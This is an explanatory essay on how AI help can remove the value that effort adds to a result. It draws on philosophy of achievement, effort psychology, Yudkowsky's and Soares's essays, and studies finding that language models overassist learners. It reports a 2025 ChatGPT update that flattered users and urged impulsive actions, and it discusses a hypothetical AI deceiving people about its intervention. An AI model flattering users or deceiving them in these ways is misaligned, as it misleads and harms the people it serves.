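# When AI Help Removes the Effort That Made a Result Worth Having

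## What goes wrong when help does the whole task

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are usually judged by whether people end up with what they asked for. That test suits many requests, but it works badly when part of a result's value comes from the person's own effort, because an assistant that supplies the whole result can remove that value.

A man with water spreading over his kitchen floor asks an AI assistant how to fix a leaking pipe. A mathematics student pastes in a homework problem and asks for the proof. A woman who has worked on a novel in the evenings for three years, and has been stuck on chapter nineteen since spring, uploads the manuscript and asks the assistant to finish it.

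An assistant can help all three people in the same way, by working out what the finished result should look like and handing it over. The man gets clear instructions, or a plumber if the assistant can make bookings, and he has everything he wanted. The student gets a correct proof that nobody needed, since textbooks already contain one, and if the exercise was meant to teach her how to find proofs, she hasn't had the practice. The novelist gets eleven competent chapters, which may suit her well if she wanted a book to sell. But if she wanted to have written a novel, the assistant has made that harder, and she may not have said which she wanted, or known.

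### Cause, constituent and evidence

Effort can matter to a result in three ways. It can cause the result, as when someone practices to gain a skill. It can also be part of the result, which is the role that philosophical theories of achievement try to explain. A tourist who reaches a summit by helicopter has the view and the photographs, but he has not climbed the mountain. Finally, effort can be evidence of ability. A teacher reads an essay partly to find out what its writer can do, and an employer looks through a portfolio for the same reason.

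We can tell these roles apart by imagining that something else replaced the effort. Suppose a pill gave people fluent French. Someone who wanted French only for a job in Lyon would lose nothing by taking the pill and skipping the exercises, because for her the exercises were only a cause of fluency. No pill could give anyone a climb, because the effort is part of climbing. When effort serves as evidence, the damage depends on what other people come to believe. A ghost-written essay misleads the teacher even when the pupil could have written a better one unaided, and some of the harm falls on people who never used the assistant, such as the other applicants for a university place. This damage is also easier to repair than the other losses, because the pupil can admit to the help or the school can set a supervised exam.

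Ordinarily, the leaking pipe involves none of the three, because the man wants a dry floor and would rather avoid the work. In the homework proof, effort is a cause, and also evidence if a teacher will mark it. In the novel, effort is mainly a constituent, though writing eleven chapters would also have made the woman a better writer, and the finished book would count as evidence if she entered it for a prize under her own name.

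These labels depend on a person's reasons for doing a task, and only loosely on the kind of task. An apprentice plumber who asks about the same pipe needs the practice. A student who loves mathematics may want to have found the proof herself, apart from any skill she gains, and then the effort is a constituent for her as well. All of these people can word their requests identically, which is a good part of why the problem is hard for an assistant.

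The roles also call for different kinds of support. Whether ready answers weaken a skill is an empirical question, and there is evidence that they can. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found that people who practised fractions with an assistant did worse than others once the researchers took it away. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) collects earlier findings that link heavy reliance on AI to quicker homework but worse exam scores, and to a weaker sense that one's ideas are one's own. That last finding bears only indirectly on the novelist. A survey can measure how much a writer feels the book is hers, but whether it matters that she wrote it is a question about value, which no experiment will settle.

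### What developers train an assistant to do

A helpfulness objective is the measure of help that developers train or design an assistant to score well on, such as users' approval or success at the task.

Developers begin with a language model that has learned only to continue text. Verma (2026) points out in *What Broke & Why* that such a model, given a question about the capital of France, may continue with more quiz questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the training that follows into three methods. In the first, developers show the model examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. In the second, they collect people's preferences among answers, usually train a second model to predict those preferences, and adjust the assistant towards answers that the second model scores highly. The third is for tasks with a checkable result, such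 as mathematics and programming. The model makes its own attempts, a program checks whether the answer matches the correct one or the code passes its tests, and training makes attempts that score well more likely.

OpenAI rates ChatGPT's answers during training on whether they are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its guidelines, and also on whether users like them, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as another signal.

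Verma describes the program-checked method as checking the destination and skipping the path, where the path is the model's own route to an answer. The method also ignores how the user got the answer. A program that checks the student's proof will give it full marks whether she found the key step or never read past the first line. Approval ratings have a different weakness: they come too early. The student clicks thumbs-up with a correct proof in front of her, three weeks before the exam. A careful rater might look ahead and prefer a hint to a full solution, so ratings could in principle favour the better kind of help, but only to the extent that raters think ahead.

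The companies say they aim for more than these scores measure. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists "maximizing helpfulness and freedom for our users" as its first general principle and describes the assistant as a tool for empowering them. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic intends for its models, goes further into what help is for. It distinguishes a user's immediate desires from the final goals behind them, and asks Claude to give weight to the person's long-term flourishing. It accepts the forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". In an example close to the student's case, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn how to write it, and then Claude should just supply it, but the situation is different if the person has said they want to get better at coding.

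By that definition, giving the student a finished proof could be poor help even though she asked for it. Anthropic uses the document to train Claude, but says that Claude's behaviour may fall short of it.

Tests of language models as teachers suggest that they often help too much. Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistants Overassist*, had language models watch a simulated student reason through a problem, fifty characters at a time, and choose whether to step in. The four models stepped in on 90 per cent of problems on average, typically after seeing less than a fifth of the reasoning. GPT-5.2 interrupted on 98 per cent of the problems that the student would have solved alone. Twenty-five people who did the same job on a set of brain teasers waited longer before stepping in and tended to offer hints where the models gave complete solutions.

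The student in that experiment was also a language model, so the result describes how the helper models behave and doesn't show what a human learner would have lost. Some of the interruptions also happened because the helpers lacked information. When Teo and colleagues let them read the whole attempt and told them whether the answer was right, they almost never stepped in on a problem the student had solved. An assistant in an ordinary chat usually has less information than that, because it sees a request but no attempt.

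The research institute Ai2 found a similar result in *TutorMoments* (2026), which used transcripts of real mathematics tutoring. Models that took over a session and were told only to tutor well tended to give too much support and seldom pushed the student to think harder. Ai2 attributes this to training for helpfulness, which usually leads an assistant to take over the difficult part of the work. Better instructions improved every model's scores, which suggests that the models can hold back to some degree but do not do so by default.

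### How this differs from other failures

In all three opening cases, the person asked for help and the assistant gave it competently and honestly. This makes the problem different from what people usually mean when they say an assistant has gone wrong.

OpenAI sorts the risks from its models into three broad categories. The assistant may pursue the wrong goal, as when a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. It may understand the task but make a mistake, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Or it may cause harm by following a harmful instruction. The novel fits the first category best, since an assistant that writes the last eleven chapters may have misunderstood what the woman wanted. The homework proof is harder to place. The student wanted the proof that night, said so, and got a correct one. The instruction also wasn't harmful in OpenAI's sense, which it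 illustrates with self-harm and violence.

The assistant isn't manipulating anyone either. The April 2025 update to ChatGPT also came out of training on approval, but readers could point to the bad answers in its conversations. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. A mathematician reading the student's proof, by contrast, would find nothing to correct.

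Refusing to help is a separate failure. If an assistant turned all three people away, the man would still have a wet floor and the student would be no better at proofs. Askell and colleagues insist that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, and they list condescension and unasked-for lecturing among the ways Claude can fail people. An assistant that made every user do the work themselves would both condescend to the man with the pipe and lecture him unasked.

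According to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026), the risk to a person's abilities depends on whether a tool performs the generative step or leaves it to the user. In these cases, that step is coming up with the proof idea or the next scene. The user has some control over this. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* observes that the same assistant can serve as explainer, critic, tutor or supplier of answers, depending partly on how people engage with it. The student could have asked for a hint and might well have got one.

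### Soares's version of the worry

In the online essay *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares says he often tells people that friendly superintelligent machines would make most of the world's problems easier to fix. A common reply is that a life without problems would be terrible, since overcoming obstacles is part of the fun. Soares agrees, and writes that an AI could destroy the value of the future by "aggressively solving everyone's problems and giving everyone everything they ask for", if it did so in a way that drained life of joy and meaning. He guesses that a good future leaves people with real decisions that have real consequences, including the chance to get things badly wrong.

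He does not see this as a reason to preserve suffering. He thinks the same future would probably end a great deal of senseless death, and stop bad things from happening to good people for no reason. He also wants to end a world where a brief lapse of judgement can bring horrific and irreversible punishment. But he does not think anyone should aim for all of this with the first powerful AI systems, because their makers have the more urgent job of getting humanity safely through the period of greatest danger.

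The machines Soares has in mind go far beyond a chat assistant. A student who regrets taking a ready-made proof can try the next problem alone, but in his scenario there may be no problems left to try. In both cases the harm comes from granting requests, so having asked for everything they got would not protect people. Soares offers little argument that obstacles are worth keeping, and he acknowledges that he doesn't know exactly what a good future consists of.

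A reader who replied to *Would we even want AI to solve all our problems?* distinguished problems people tackle for the sake of the solution from those they tackle for the sake of the problem. Many cancer researchers surely find meaning in their part of the search for a cure, the reader wrote, but no sane person would refuse to press a button that eliminated cancer. In the opening cases, the pipe is a smaller problem that people just want solved, and the novel is, for some writers at least, one they take on for its own sake.

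The same reader pointed out that a problem is more absorbing, and solving it more rewarding, when something important depends on the answer. If machines dealt with everything important and left people the puzzles, people might value the puzzles less than they had valued the old problems. The reader wondered whether immersive simulations of the search for a cure could fill the gap. The simulations would keep the work difficult, but no patients would depend on the result.

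## Why effort can be part of what makes an outcome valuable

Philosopher Gwen Bradford's post *Featured Philosop-her* makes the argument for difficulty that is mostly missing from Soares's essay. It condenses her 2015 book *Achievement*, the most detailed theory so far of what achievements are and why they are worth having.

### What counts as an achievement

On Bradford's theory, an achievement consists of a process and the product it leads to. The product may be separate from the activity, like a novel, or the activity itself, like a musical performance. The process has to be difficult, and the person has to bring about the product competently. The product needn't have any value, such as being past the finish line at the end of a marathon.

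Bradford uses "difficulty" to mean effort, which she measures relative to the person doing the task. Tying shoelaces is no achievement for most adults, but it can be one for a man with one arm. She distinguishes difficulty from complexity with two examples, which Hasko von Kriegstein (2016) reports in *Review of Gwen Bradford*. A conversation in one's native language is very complex but quite easy, while holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is simple but hard. She thinks complex tasks are usually difficult only because they usually take effort.

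Bradford counts only effort above a certain intensity. If she added up all effort, many hours of gently rolling a ball from hand to hand could count as more difficult than an hour of intense ice hockey, a comparison that Lisa Forsberg and Anthony Skelton use in *Achievement and Enhancement*. Suppose hockey takes nine units of effort an hour and rolling the ball takes one. Twenty hours with the ball add up to twenty units, more than twice the total for an hour of hockey. But if only effort above five units an hour counts, the hour of hockey scores four and the ball scores nothing, however long the rolling goes on. To be an achievement, an activity must score well above the average for activities of its kind, so a marathon needs a higher score than a board game.

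Bradford does not define effort. Von Kriegstein complains that this makes it hard to know what she would say about people so absorbed in a task that they work very hard without having to force themselves.

The requirement of competence rules out flukes. If a noise startles an archer and a gust of wind carries her stray arrow to the target, the hit is not an achievement. Roughly, Bradford thinks that people cause something competently when they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions bring it about. Von Kriegstein's *Succeeding Competently* (2019) explains how Bradford would measure competence. A belief weighs more if it covers more of the chain of causes. The degree of competence is the total weight of a person's justified true beliefs about that chain, divided by the total weight of all the justified true beliefs that anyone could have about it. Tying a shoe competently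 therefore takes much less knowledge than building a robot competently.

### The argument from equal products

It would be simpler to say that an achievement is worth whatever its product is worth. Finding a cure for cancer would be a great achievement because the cure would save lives. Bradford (2012), in *The Value of Achievements*, argues that the product can't account for all of the value. Her book makes the case with two novelists:

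1. If an achievement were worth only what its product is worth, two achievements with equally valuable products would be equally valuable.
2. Smith and Jones write equally good novels.
3. Jones's achievement is the better one.
4. So an achievement is not worth only what its product is worth.
5. The relevant difference between the two men is that Jones found the work much more difficult.
6. So difficulty itself adds value.

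Smith is a novelist with the usual troubles, including some writer's block and some wasted months, but he also has some good days. Jones has the same troubles and worse ones. *Gwen Bradford, Achievement* (Patrick Hassan, 2015) quotes a passage in which Jones's house burns down with several months of work in it, his dog dies, his wife leaves him, and he suffers from a depression that can make an ordinary day agonizing.

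Everest is a simpler case, because being on top of a mountain has almost no value in itself. Sukaina Hirji points out in *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018) that if only the product counted, someone who climbed Everest instead of taking a helicopter would just have wasted her effort. Someone who held that view could reply that the climb itself is the product, but would then have to explain what is good about climbing. Bradford expects the explanation to mention tenacity, strength or courage, and she thinks it would then rely on difficulty again.

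A result can also be valuable with or without the effort. Someone who writes a dissertation learns a great deal about her subject. If a pill had given her the same knowledge, it would still be well worth having, but she could hardly be proud of it in the same way.

The helicopter passenger and the person who takes the pill both skip the process, so their cases support only the claim that the process matters. Smith and Jones both wrote every page, and theirs is the only comparison that supports the stronger claim that a harder process is worth more. This distinction matters for AI help because an assistant can write a chapter for someone or just make the writing easier.

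Hassan doubts that every kind of difficulty adds value equally. Some of Jones's difficulties are part of writing a novel, while others, such as the fire, only got in the way. Tennis is harder on a run-down court with terrible racquets, but the players don't seem to deserve more admiration for it. Weightlifters make a lift more impressive by adding weight to the bar, not by numbing their fingers. If Hassan is right, Jones is a poor example. A better one would compare two novels, one of which was harder to write because of difficulties that are part of novel writing. But those difficulties would probably show in the finished books, which would then no longer be equal.

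### Will, reason and their combination

Bradford uses perfectionism to explain why difficulty is valuable even though people generally try to avoid it. Perfectionism, a theory with roots in Aristotle, holds that it is good for people to exercise the capacities most characteristic of human beings. Perfectionists nearly always include reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Every achievement exercises both, because doing something difficult takes will and doing it competently takes reason.

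Bradford thinks the will obviously belongs among the human capacities whose exercise is valuable, but von Kriegstein isn't sure it is that obvious. Some readers might accept the claim while thinking of Kant's good will, which chooses what morality requires, and then find that Bradford means strenuous effort of any kind.

Bradford also holds that an achievement is an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values of its parts. An achievement is worth more than that sum because it exercises the will and reason together in one process. If W is the value of exercising the will and R the value of exercising reason, an achievement is worth W + R + U, where U is the extra value of their unity. Bradford calls this its essential value. A valuable product adds to the overall value, but an achievement does not need one.

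Her book came out years before today's chat assistants, but its argument applies to them. Suppose an assistant writes the novelist's last eleven chapters, and she spends the evenings this saves holding a heavy rock over her head and then doing crosswords that she finds easy. She has a finished novel and has exercised both her will and her reason, but she still lacks U because no single process called on both. Separate exercise therefore doesn't replace what she lost when the assistant wrote the chapters.

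However, another complete achievement could replace it. If she trained for a marathon instead, and this demanded as much of her will and reason as writing the chapters would have, she would lose no essential value. Bradford's theory gives her a reason to achieve something, but it doesn't explain why she should care so much about finishing this particular novel. It also implies that simulated searches for a cancer cure could have all the essential value of real research.

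### Achievements that take little effort

If achievements require effort, then nothing a person does with ease can be an achievement for that person. Bradford considers the violinist Jascha Heifetz, who plays Paganini's famously difficult caprices without any effort. She accepts that his playing is not an achievement *for Heifetz*, but tries to soften this conclusion by calling the performance an achievement in a looser sense, since the caprices are difficult for talented violinists in general.

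Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, finds this unconvincing. Heifetz gave the performance and the other talented violinists did not, so if it wasn't an achievement for him, it wasn't an achievement for anyone.

Bradford could say that the real achievement lay in the years of practice. Von Kriegstein replies that some lower-league footballer has surely worked as hard as Lionel Messi and turned out mediocre, yet Messi still achieves more on the pitch. Hirji imagines a violinist who prepares for months and then injures his wrist just before the concert. He has practised as much as if he had performed, but he has achieved less.

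Pointing to practice helps even less with an inspired poet, who might write superb short poems in sudden bursts after preparing only by reading books she loves. On Bradford's theory, the value comes from actually exercising the will, and this poet has hardly used hers. It wouldn't help Bradford to say that most writers would have to struggle to produce such poems, if they managed it at all. Ian Dunkle's *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (2019) describes a similar case, in which a novelist named Sofía drafts her best book in two months that seem to fly by. Dunkle also thinks it odd that becoming very good at something should make each later success worth less.

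The cases of the poet and the novelist are good reasons to stop treating effort as a requirement for an outcome to be valuable. Effort might still add value when people have to make it, as Jones did.

### Other accounts of difficulty and skill

Hirji keeps the perfectionism but drops the requirement of difficulty. She thinks people achieve something when they competently produce something in a way that tests the limit of one of their capacities. These capacities probably include practical and theoretical reasoning, creativity, physical ability and the will. Testing a limit often takes effort, but ease can also show how far someone has developed a skill. Heifetz's performance is an achievement for him as a musician, though we learn little from it about his perseverance.

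Hirji's main example comes from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted poets in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, where he writes masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off against her will, and she manages to write a few middling sonnets on scraps of paper. On Bradford's theory, if Judith struggled more than William, her achievement has more essential value than his. It would have been worth less if she had faced fewer obstacles and written far better poems. Hirji finds this hard to accept, since it seems natural to say that injustice kept Judith from achieving what she could have.

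Bradford could reply that William's poems have great value of another kind, and that writing anything at all in Judith's position was remarkable. Hirji agrees that it was remarkable, but she thinks Judith's achievement was largely one of will and that her creative powers went mostly unused. Hirji accepts that there is then no single answer to who achieved more. She also admits that what counts as testing a limit is vague, and she doesn't offer a final list of capacities.

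Dunkle keeps difficulty but measures it by other people's effort. On his account, something is difficult if an average competitor would have to put considerably more effort into it than into an average task of the same kind. The competition can be implicit. A philosopher's book competes with other works in the field, and a sprinter far ahead of everyone else would eventually compete with his own earlier times. Sofía's novel counts as a major achievement because most novelists would have had to work very hard to write it.

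Dunkle's account also deals with pointless suffering. Suppose a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies burn, under his skin before he starts an essay. If he writes just as well through the pain, he gets some credit for the extra effort under Bradford's theory but none under Dunkle's, because other writers could produce the same essay without it. Dunkle also drops the requirement of competence. In one example, an average batter misjudges a pitch and swings lower than he meant to, but the two mistakes cancel out and he wins the game with a home run. Dunkle counts this as a highly valuable achievement despite the luck involved.

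The obvious objection is that personal struggles seem to matter. The jazz guitarist Django Reinhardt lost the use of two fingers on his fretting hand and went on to become one of the greatest players in the world. Dunkle replies that learning to play again was a separate achievement, which we should not compare directly with learning to play with four fingers. He says we should judge Reinhardt's music like anyone else's, and that doing otherwise would be condescending. This reply works well for Reinhardt, but it depends heavily on how we sort activities into kinds, and Dunkle leaves a full account of that to later work.

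Von Kriegstein accepts that an achievement can be difficult either because it demands a lot of effort from the person or because an average adult would probably fail at it. He disagrees with Bradford more sharply about what has to connect a person to a success. One of her examples is Rudy, a good driver who thinks his car runs on AA batteries. She believes he would drive more competently if he understood the engine. Von Kriegstein thinks Rudy would only be better at talking about cars or mending them. Someone who had read everything about driving but had never sat in a car would still be a bad driver.

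He proposes instead that people's actions must make success likely, and that people must act as they do because it makes success likely. Suppose a man wants to save his friend's brewery and orders ten thousand litres of beer from it without knowing that his friend owns it. The order makes success likely, but he didn't place it for that reason. In another example, Oliver wants to be a millionaire by 24 and starts a pornography business that is on course to make him one. Then a new government bans the trade, and an uncle, outraged to learn what Oliver does, dies of a heart attack and leaves him a fortune. Oliver worked hard, had a good plan and reached his goal, but the ban ruined the plan. If he had foreseen the ban, he could not reasonably have relied on that plan.

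Von Kriegstein adds that many people in Oliver's position would say they had not really reached their goal. They wanted to *make* themselves rich, just as a mountaineer wants to get to the summit in a certain way. He suggests finding out what a goal includes by asking the person to imagine different ways it might come about and say which would count. An assistant could ask the novelist the same question.

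### Do people simply overrate effort?

All these accounts rely on intuitions about cases, and psychologists have found reasons to distrust people's intuitions about effort. In 1959 Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills had women read aloud either very embarrassing sexual material or something milder before they could join a discussion group. The discussion was deliberately dull, but women who had gone through the harsher initiation rated it more highly. People who have gone through a lot to get something tend to convince themselves that it was worth it, which psychologists call effort justification.

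The effort heuristic, a habit of judging quality by effort, also affects how people see others' work. In 2004, Justin Kruger and colleagues told readers that a poet had spent either four or eighteen hours on the same poem, and those who heard the higher figure thought the poem was better. In 2012, Michael Norton and colleagues reported that people who had assembled a plain IKEA storage box offered more money for it than others offered for an identical ready-made box. The researchers named this the IKEA effect.

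A sceptic can use these findings against the third step of Bradford's argument. Perhaps people prefer Jones's achievement only because they habitually treat effort as a sign of worth, and Jones put in more effort. This objection has some force, because it gives us reason to discount what people say about the value of their own past struggles, including anything the novelist might say about her months on chapter nineteen. It also casts doubt on the idea that more difficulty always means more value, since a bias towards effort would lead people to make the same judgements even if that idea were false.

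But the experimenters asked what people thought of a discussion, a poem and a box, whereas Bradford stipulates that the two novels are equally good and asks about what the two men did. Some readers may forget the stipulation and imagine that Jones's book is deeper, and the effort heuristic would explain their answer. It less clearly explains the answers of readers who keep the stipulation in mind. Effort justification can't account for the Everest case, because most people who think more highly of the climb than of the helicopter ride have never climbed Everest.

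The sceptic also needs to show that the preference is a mistake. Someone who offers extra for a box she built may be overrating the box, or she may be putting a reasonable value on having built it. We can't tell which from her bid. We can call it an error only if we already assume that having made something is worth nothing, which is the point in dispute.

Choices that people make in advance are better evidence, since people have no past effort to justify when they make them. Bradford points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily get better bread and beer elsewhere. She also imagines a utopia where everything, including a cure for boredom, comes at the touch of a button, and suspects that people there would still look for challenges. Dunkle agrees but thinks they would want competition, with themselves or with others, and would have no interest in effort for its own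 sake. Home brewers may just like other people's company. These choices suggest that people want something from difficult activities besides the product, but they don't show what it is.

### What the accounts imply about help

Most of what follows is inference, because these philosophers were not writing about AI assistants. Forsberg and Skelton come closest when they ask whether drugs that improve concentration or skill undermine achievement. They point out that running shoes and tutors also reduce effort.

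On Bradford's account, less effort means a less valuable achievement if nothing else changes. In *Ethics of Genetic Enhancement and Diminished Achievements*, Nucharee Wongsamut (2025) identifies this account as the basis for the common complaint that genetic enhancement would diminish what people achieve. But a smaller achievement can still be an achievement. In one of Forsberg and Skelton's examples, a physics student takes a drug to help her concentrate, goes on studying very hard and eventually becomes a physicist. They think she has clearly achieved something, though perhaps less than she would have without the drug. By the same reasoning, the mathematics student could have an assistant check her algebra and still achieve something, but if it gave her a complete proof, she would have nothing difficult left to do. Since Bradford counts only intense effort, an assistant could also take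 over long stretches of light, tedious work without making the achievement less valuable.

Forsberg and Skelton also note that people with enhanced abilities could take on harder things. The novelist might likewise use AI help to attempt a more ambitious book than she could have managed alone, in which case her total effort need not fall.

On Hirji's account, help is harmless, and can even do good, if the person still uses their own skill and creativity. Taking over Judith's chores would have helped her achieve more as a poet, but writing her sonnets for her would have left her talent as idle as before. Forsberg and Skelton similarly conclude that a drug makes an achievement possible if it gives a gifted but easily distracted violinist just enough focus to play as well as his talent allows. This suggests that an assistant could safely keep track of the dates in the novelist's plot, but that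 she should invent the next scene herself.

Under von Kriegstein's condition, the result depends on the person's goal. A student who asks a capable assistant for a proof makes it very likely that she will get one, and she asks for that reason. If she only wanted to have a proof, she has succeeded competently but without difficulty, since asking was easy. If she wanted to find the proof herself, she hasn't reached her goal.

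Dunkle's account has the strangest consequence, which is that help given to other people can change the value of what someone does alone. Suppose an average novel takes an average writer 100 units of effort, and the woman's novel would take the same writer 150. Her achievement depends on the difference of 50. If every novelist then gets an assistant that halves the work, the figures drop to 50 and 75 and the difference to 25, even if she never uses the assistant herself. Dunkle doesn't discuss this case, but he accepts something similar about baseball, where changing the rules to make a hit easier or harder would change its value.

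AI can also make her achievement worth more than before, if assistants halve the work on ordinary novels but are useless for one like hers. The figures are then 50 and 150. The comparison might also not apply to her if writing without AI counts as a separate activity, as learning to play with two fingers did for Reinhardt. She would do better on Bradford's account in either case, because it counts her own effort, which will be further above the average if other novelists start working less hard.

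## How much of a result is the person's own when an AI helps

Most people would call the proof the mathematics student's own if she found it an hour after asking the assistant for a hint, but not if the assistant wrote all of it. A lot of help falls between a hint and a finished proof, and it is then hard to tell how much of the result belongs to the person.

*Preemption* is help that brings about an outcome and so removes the person's chance to reach it by their own effort. Someone who fills in the last clue of a friend's crossword has preempted the friend. Preemption does no harm when the person never wanted the chance, as with the leaking pipe. Some cases can be partly undone. The novelist could delete the assistant's eleven chapters and write her own, though she might struggle to forget what happens in them.

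Enabling help makes people better able to do something and leaves them to do it. Glasses let a short-sighted man read, but he does the reading. A coach can tell a sprinter that she stands up too early out of the blocks, but she still has to run the race. To detect preemption, it is better to ask whether the help did the very thing the person wanted to do. We can't detect it by asking whether the person could have managed alone, because the short-sighted man may be unable to read a word without his glasses.

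Other help is used only if it's needed. A safety rope holds a climber if she falls, which may save her life but doesn't take her any higher. A helicopter crew that promised to carry her to the summit if she got tired would guarantee much more.

A machine can also be much better than people at a task without helping them do it. A chess program may play far better than any human, but a player who never consults it still has to find every move.

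### An AI that tops up your earnings

In his essay *Free to Optimize*, AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a very powerful AI whose goal is for you to make at least $1,000,000. It predicts from your mind and circumstances that you will earn $999,750 by yourself, so it gives you $250 and leaves, and you earn the rest. How much of the million did you make?

If we count who contributed which dollars, you made 99.975 per cent of the money. But we could also say that you made no difference to the total, because the AI would have covered any shortfall. If you had done nothing all year, it would have foreseen that and given you the whole million.

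Yudkowsky compares this with an AI that gives you a flat $1,000,000 as a general policy and leaves you to earn your $999,750, for a total of $1,999,750. The flat gift is four thousand times as large as the $250 top-up, but on the second way of counting, it interferes less with your life. If you earn *e* dollars, the flat gift leaves you with 1,000,000 + *e*, so every dollar you earn is an extra dollar. The top-up leaves you with *e* + (1,000,000 − *e*), which is always 1,000,000 as long as you earn no more than that. The table adds an AI that gives everyone $250 and has no target.

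| You earn | Total with a fixed $250 | Total with a top-up to $1,000,000 | Total with a flat $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,250 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

In the bottom row, the fixed gift and the top-up are the same payment with the same result. They differ only in what would have happened if you had earned less.

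Yudkowsky considers the objection that the AI has left, so if you had stopped working at that point you would have ended up with $250. His reply relies on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory. A very reliable predictor lets you take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and a visible $1,000. It has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. People who take one box treat their choice and the prediction as linked. By the same reasoning, if you had decided to slack off, the AI would have predicted it and given you more. People who take both boxes, because nothing they do now can change the contents, have less reason to accept this. But the disagreement disappears if the AI waits until December and then makes up the difference, since your work then doesn't affect the total.

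Now suppose the AI gives you the flat million because it has forecast your earnings and wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The payment is the same, but your work again makes no difference. Yudkowsky thinks people can reasonably care how they reach some results, though he concedes that it seems odd to care how a helper reached its decision when its actions are identical. A reader who replied to *Free to Optimize* suggested a simpler test, which is to ask what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. That test gives the right answer in all these cases without anyone having to inspect the AI's reasoning.

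A guaranteed success can still be your own. Suppose a father decides, without telling his daughter, to pay whatever she lacks for the deposit on a flat, but she saves the full amount herself. She earned the deposit through her own saving, though she had less control than she thought over whether she would get the flat. Similarly, the climber with a helicopter on call was certain to reach the summit, but whether she climbed it depended on her. A student who keeps an AI assistant open in another tab but finds a proof without asking it anything has also done the work herself.

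### Help that people come to rely on

Yudkowsky sees two dangers in help from someone much more capable. The help may be so strong that people's choices no longer affect whether they get the outcomes they want. Or people may think the help is so reliable that they no longer feel any pressure to use their own strength. His example is children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds, who could still do things but may not be motivated enough to do them. He adds that not every overhelped child turns out this way.

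Since loss of motivation depends on what people believe, a helper could pretend that it won't step in, then step in anyway when things go badly. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work too well for US Federal Reserve chairs Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke. A superintelligent machine might deceive people more successfully, but he still rejects the idea because people want to steer their own lives, and a false belief that they are steering doesn't satisfy that wish. The lie also wouldn't remove the other danger, because the student might work harder if she thought nobody would rescue her, but the rescue would still be certain. He is reluctant to alter people so that they don't relax when they expect help, and would rather look for changes to their surroundings first.

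Yudkowsky's own proposal comes from law. Courts follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict the legal consequences of their actions and plan around them. Gravity is predictable too. People know it doesn't change to suit them, so when they build an aeroplane they learn to use gravity rather than pray for an exception. Yudkowsky suggests that a powerful AI could give people a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for them to understand, and otherwise leave them alone. He says he hasn't thought of a less harmful form of help, but allows that one may exist.

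One reader of the essay suspected that rules good enough to improve people's lives would have to be so complicated that they would amount to an intelligence of their own. Another asked whether the AI would still be determining everything if it chose the rules. Yudkowsky notes that modern legal systems fail his test because no single person can know all the regulations.

A dictionary meets the standard quite well because it gives every reader the same definition and doesn't change an entry to make somebody's essay succeed. A chat assistant that works out what each user wants and then secures it is further from the standard. But good coaches also adapt to the people they train, so adapting can't be wrong in itself. The problem in the money case was that the AI adapted its help to keep the result fixed.

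### Four measures of a contribution

Most results aren't measured in money. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, Danaher and Nyholm (2020) propose four factors for judging how much someone has achieved, building on Bradford's theory and on work about when people deserve praise.

One factor in achievement is the value of the output. Danaher and Nyholm, like Bradford, don't require the product to be valuable, but they think a more valuable one makes for a greater achievement. Another factor is the person's causal contribution, which has to be significant and not depend too much on luck. A lottery winner helped cause his fortune by buying the ticket, but the ticket won by luck.

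Danaher and Nyholm also consider the burden on the person, which includes time, attention and stress as well as effort. An amateur may suffer more during a marathon than a professional does, but the professional has spent years training and given up time with family. Burdens that people add arbitrarily, just to make a task harder, don't add to the achievement. The last measure is how voluntary the action was. Someone forced at gunpoint to finish a marathon has still achieved something, so this too is a matter of degree. They give no formula for combining the four measures and ask for an overall judgement.

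Danaher and Nyholm apply the measures to people who work alongside machines. Engineers who design a car for robots to build are *directing*, and they keep the creative part of the work. Mechanics who repair the robots are *maintaining* them. Danaher and Nyholm compare the mechanics to a touring musician's road crew, whose work is necessary but less valuable than the performance. In *order-following* work, the machine makes the plan and people carry it out, as when an Amazon warehouse worker collects goods along a route an algorithm chose. The worker has little room for creativity.

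Directing is usually best for the worker, but it has limits. The designers of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, set up its training, but the program worked out its own strategies, and some of its moves surprised them. Danaher and Nyholm therefore deny that the designers were responsible for those moves in any meaningful sense. The designers could still claim the separate achievement of building a program that played brilliantly.

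### Prompting for an essay, a program and a picture

Danaher and Nyholm were writing about factories and warehouses, but we can use the same measures for someone who types requests to an AI.

Suppose a student pastes an assignment's title into an AI and hands in the essay that comes back. She acted voluntarily and the essay may be good, but it took her a minute and she contributed very little. The essay wouldn't exist without her, but a classmate who pasted in the same title would have received much the same one. Now suppose she reads the sources, decides what she thinks, and gives the AI two pages of notes to turn into paragraphs. She can fairly claim the argument, though not the sentences, because the essay would have argued for something else if she had reached a different conclusion.

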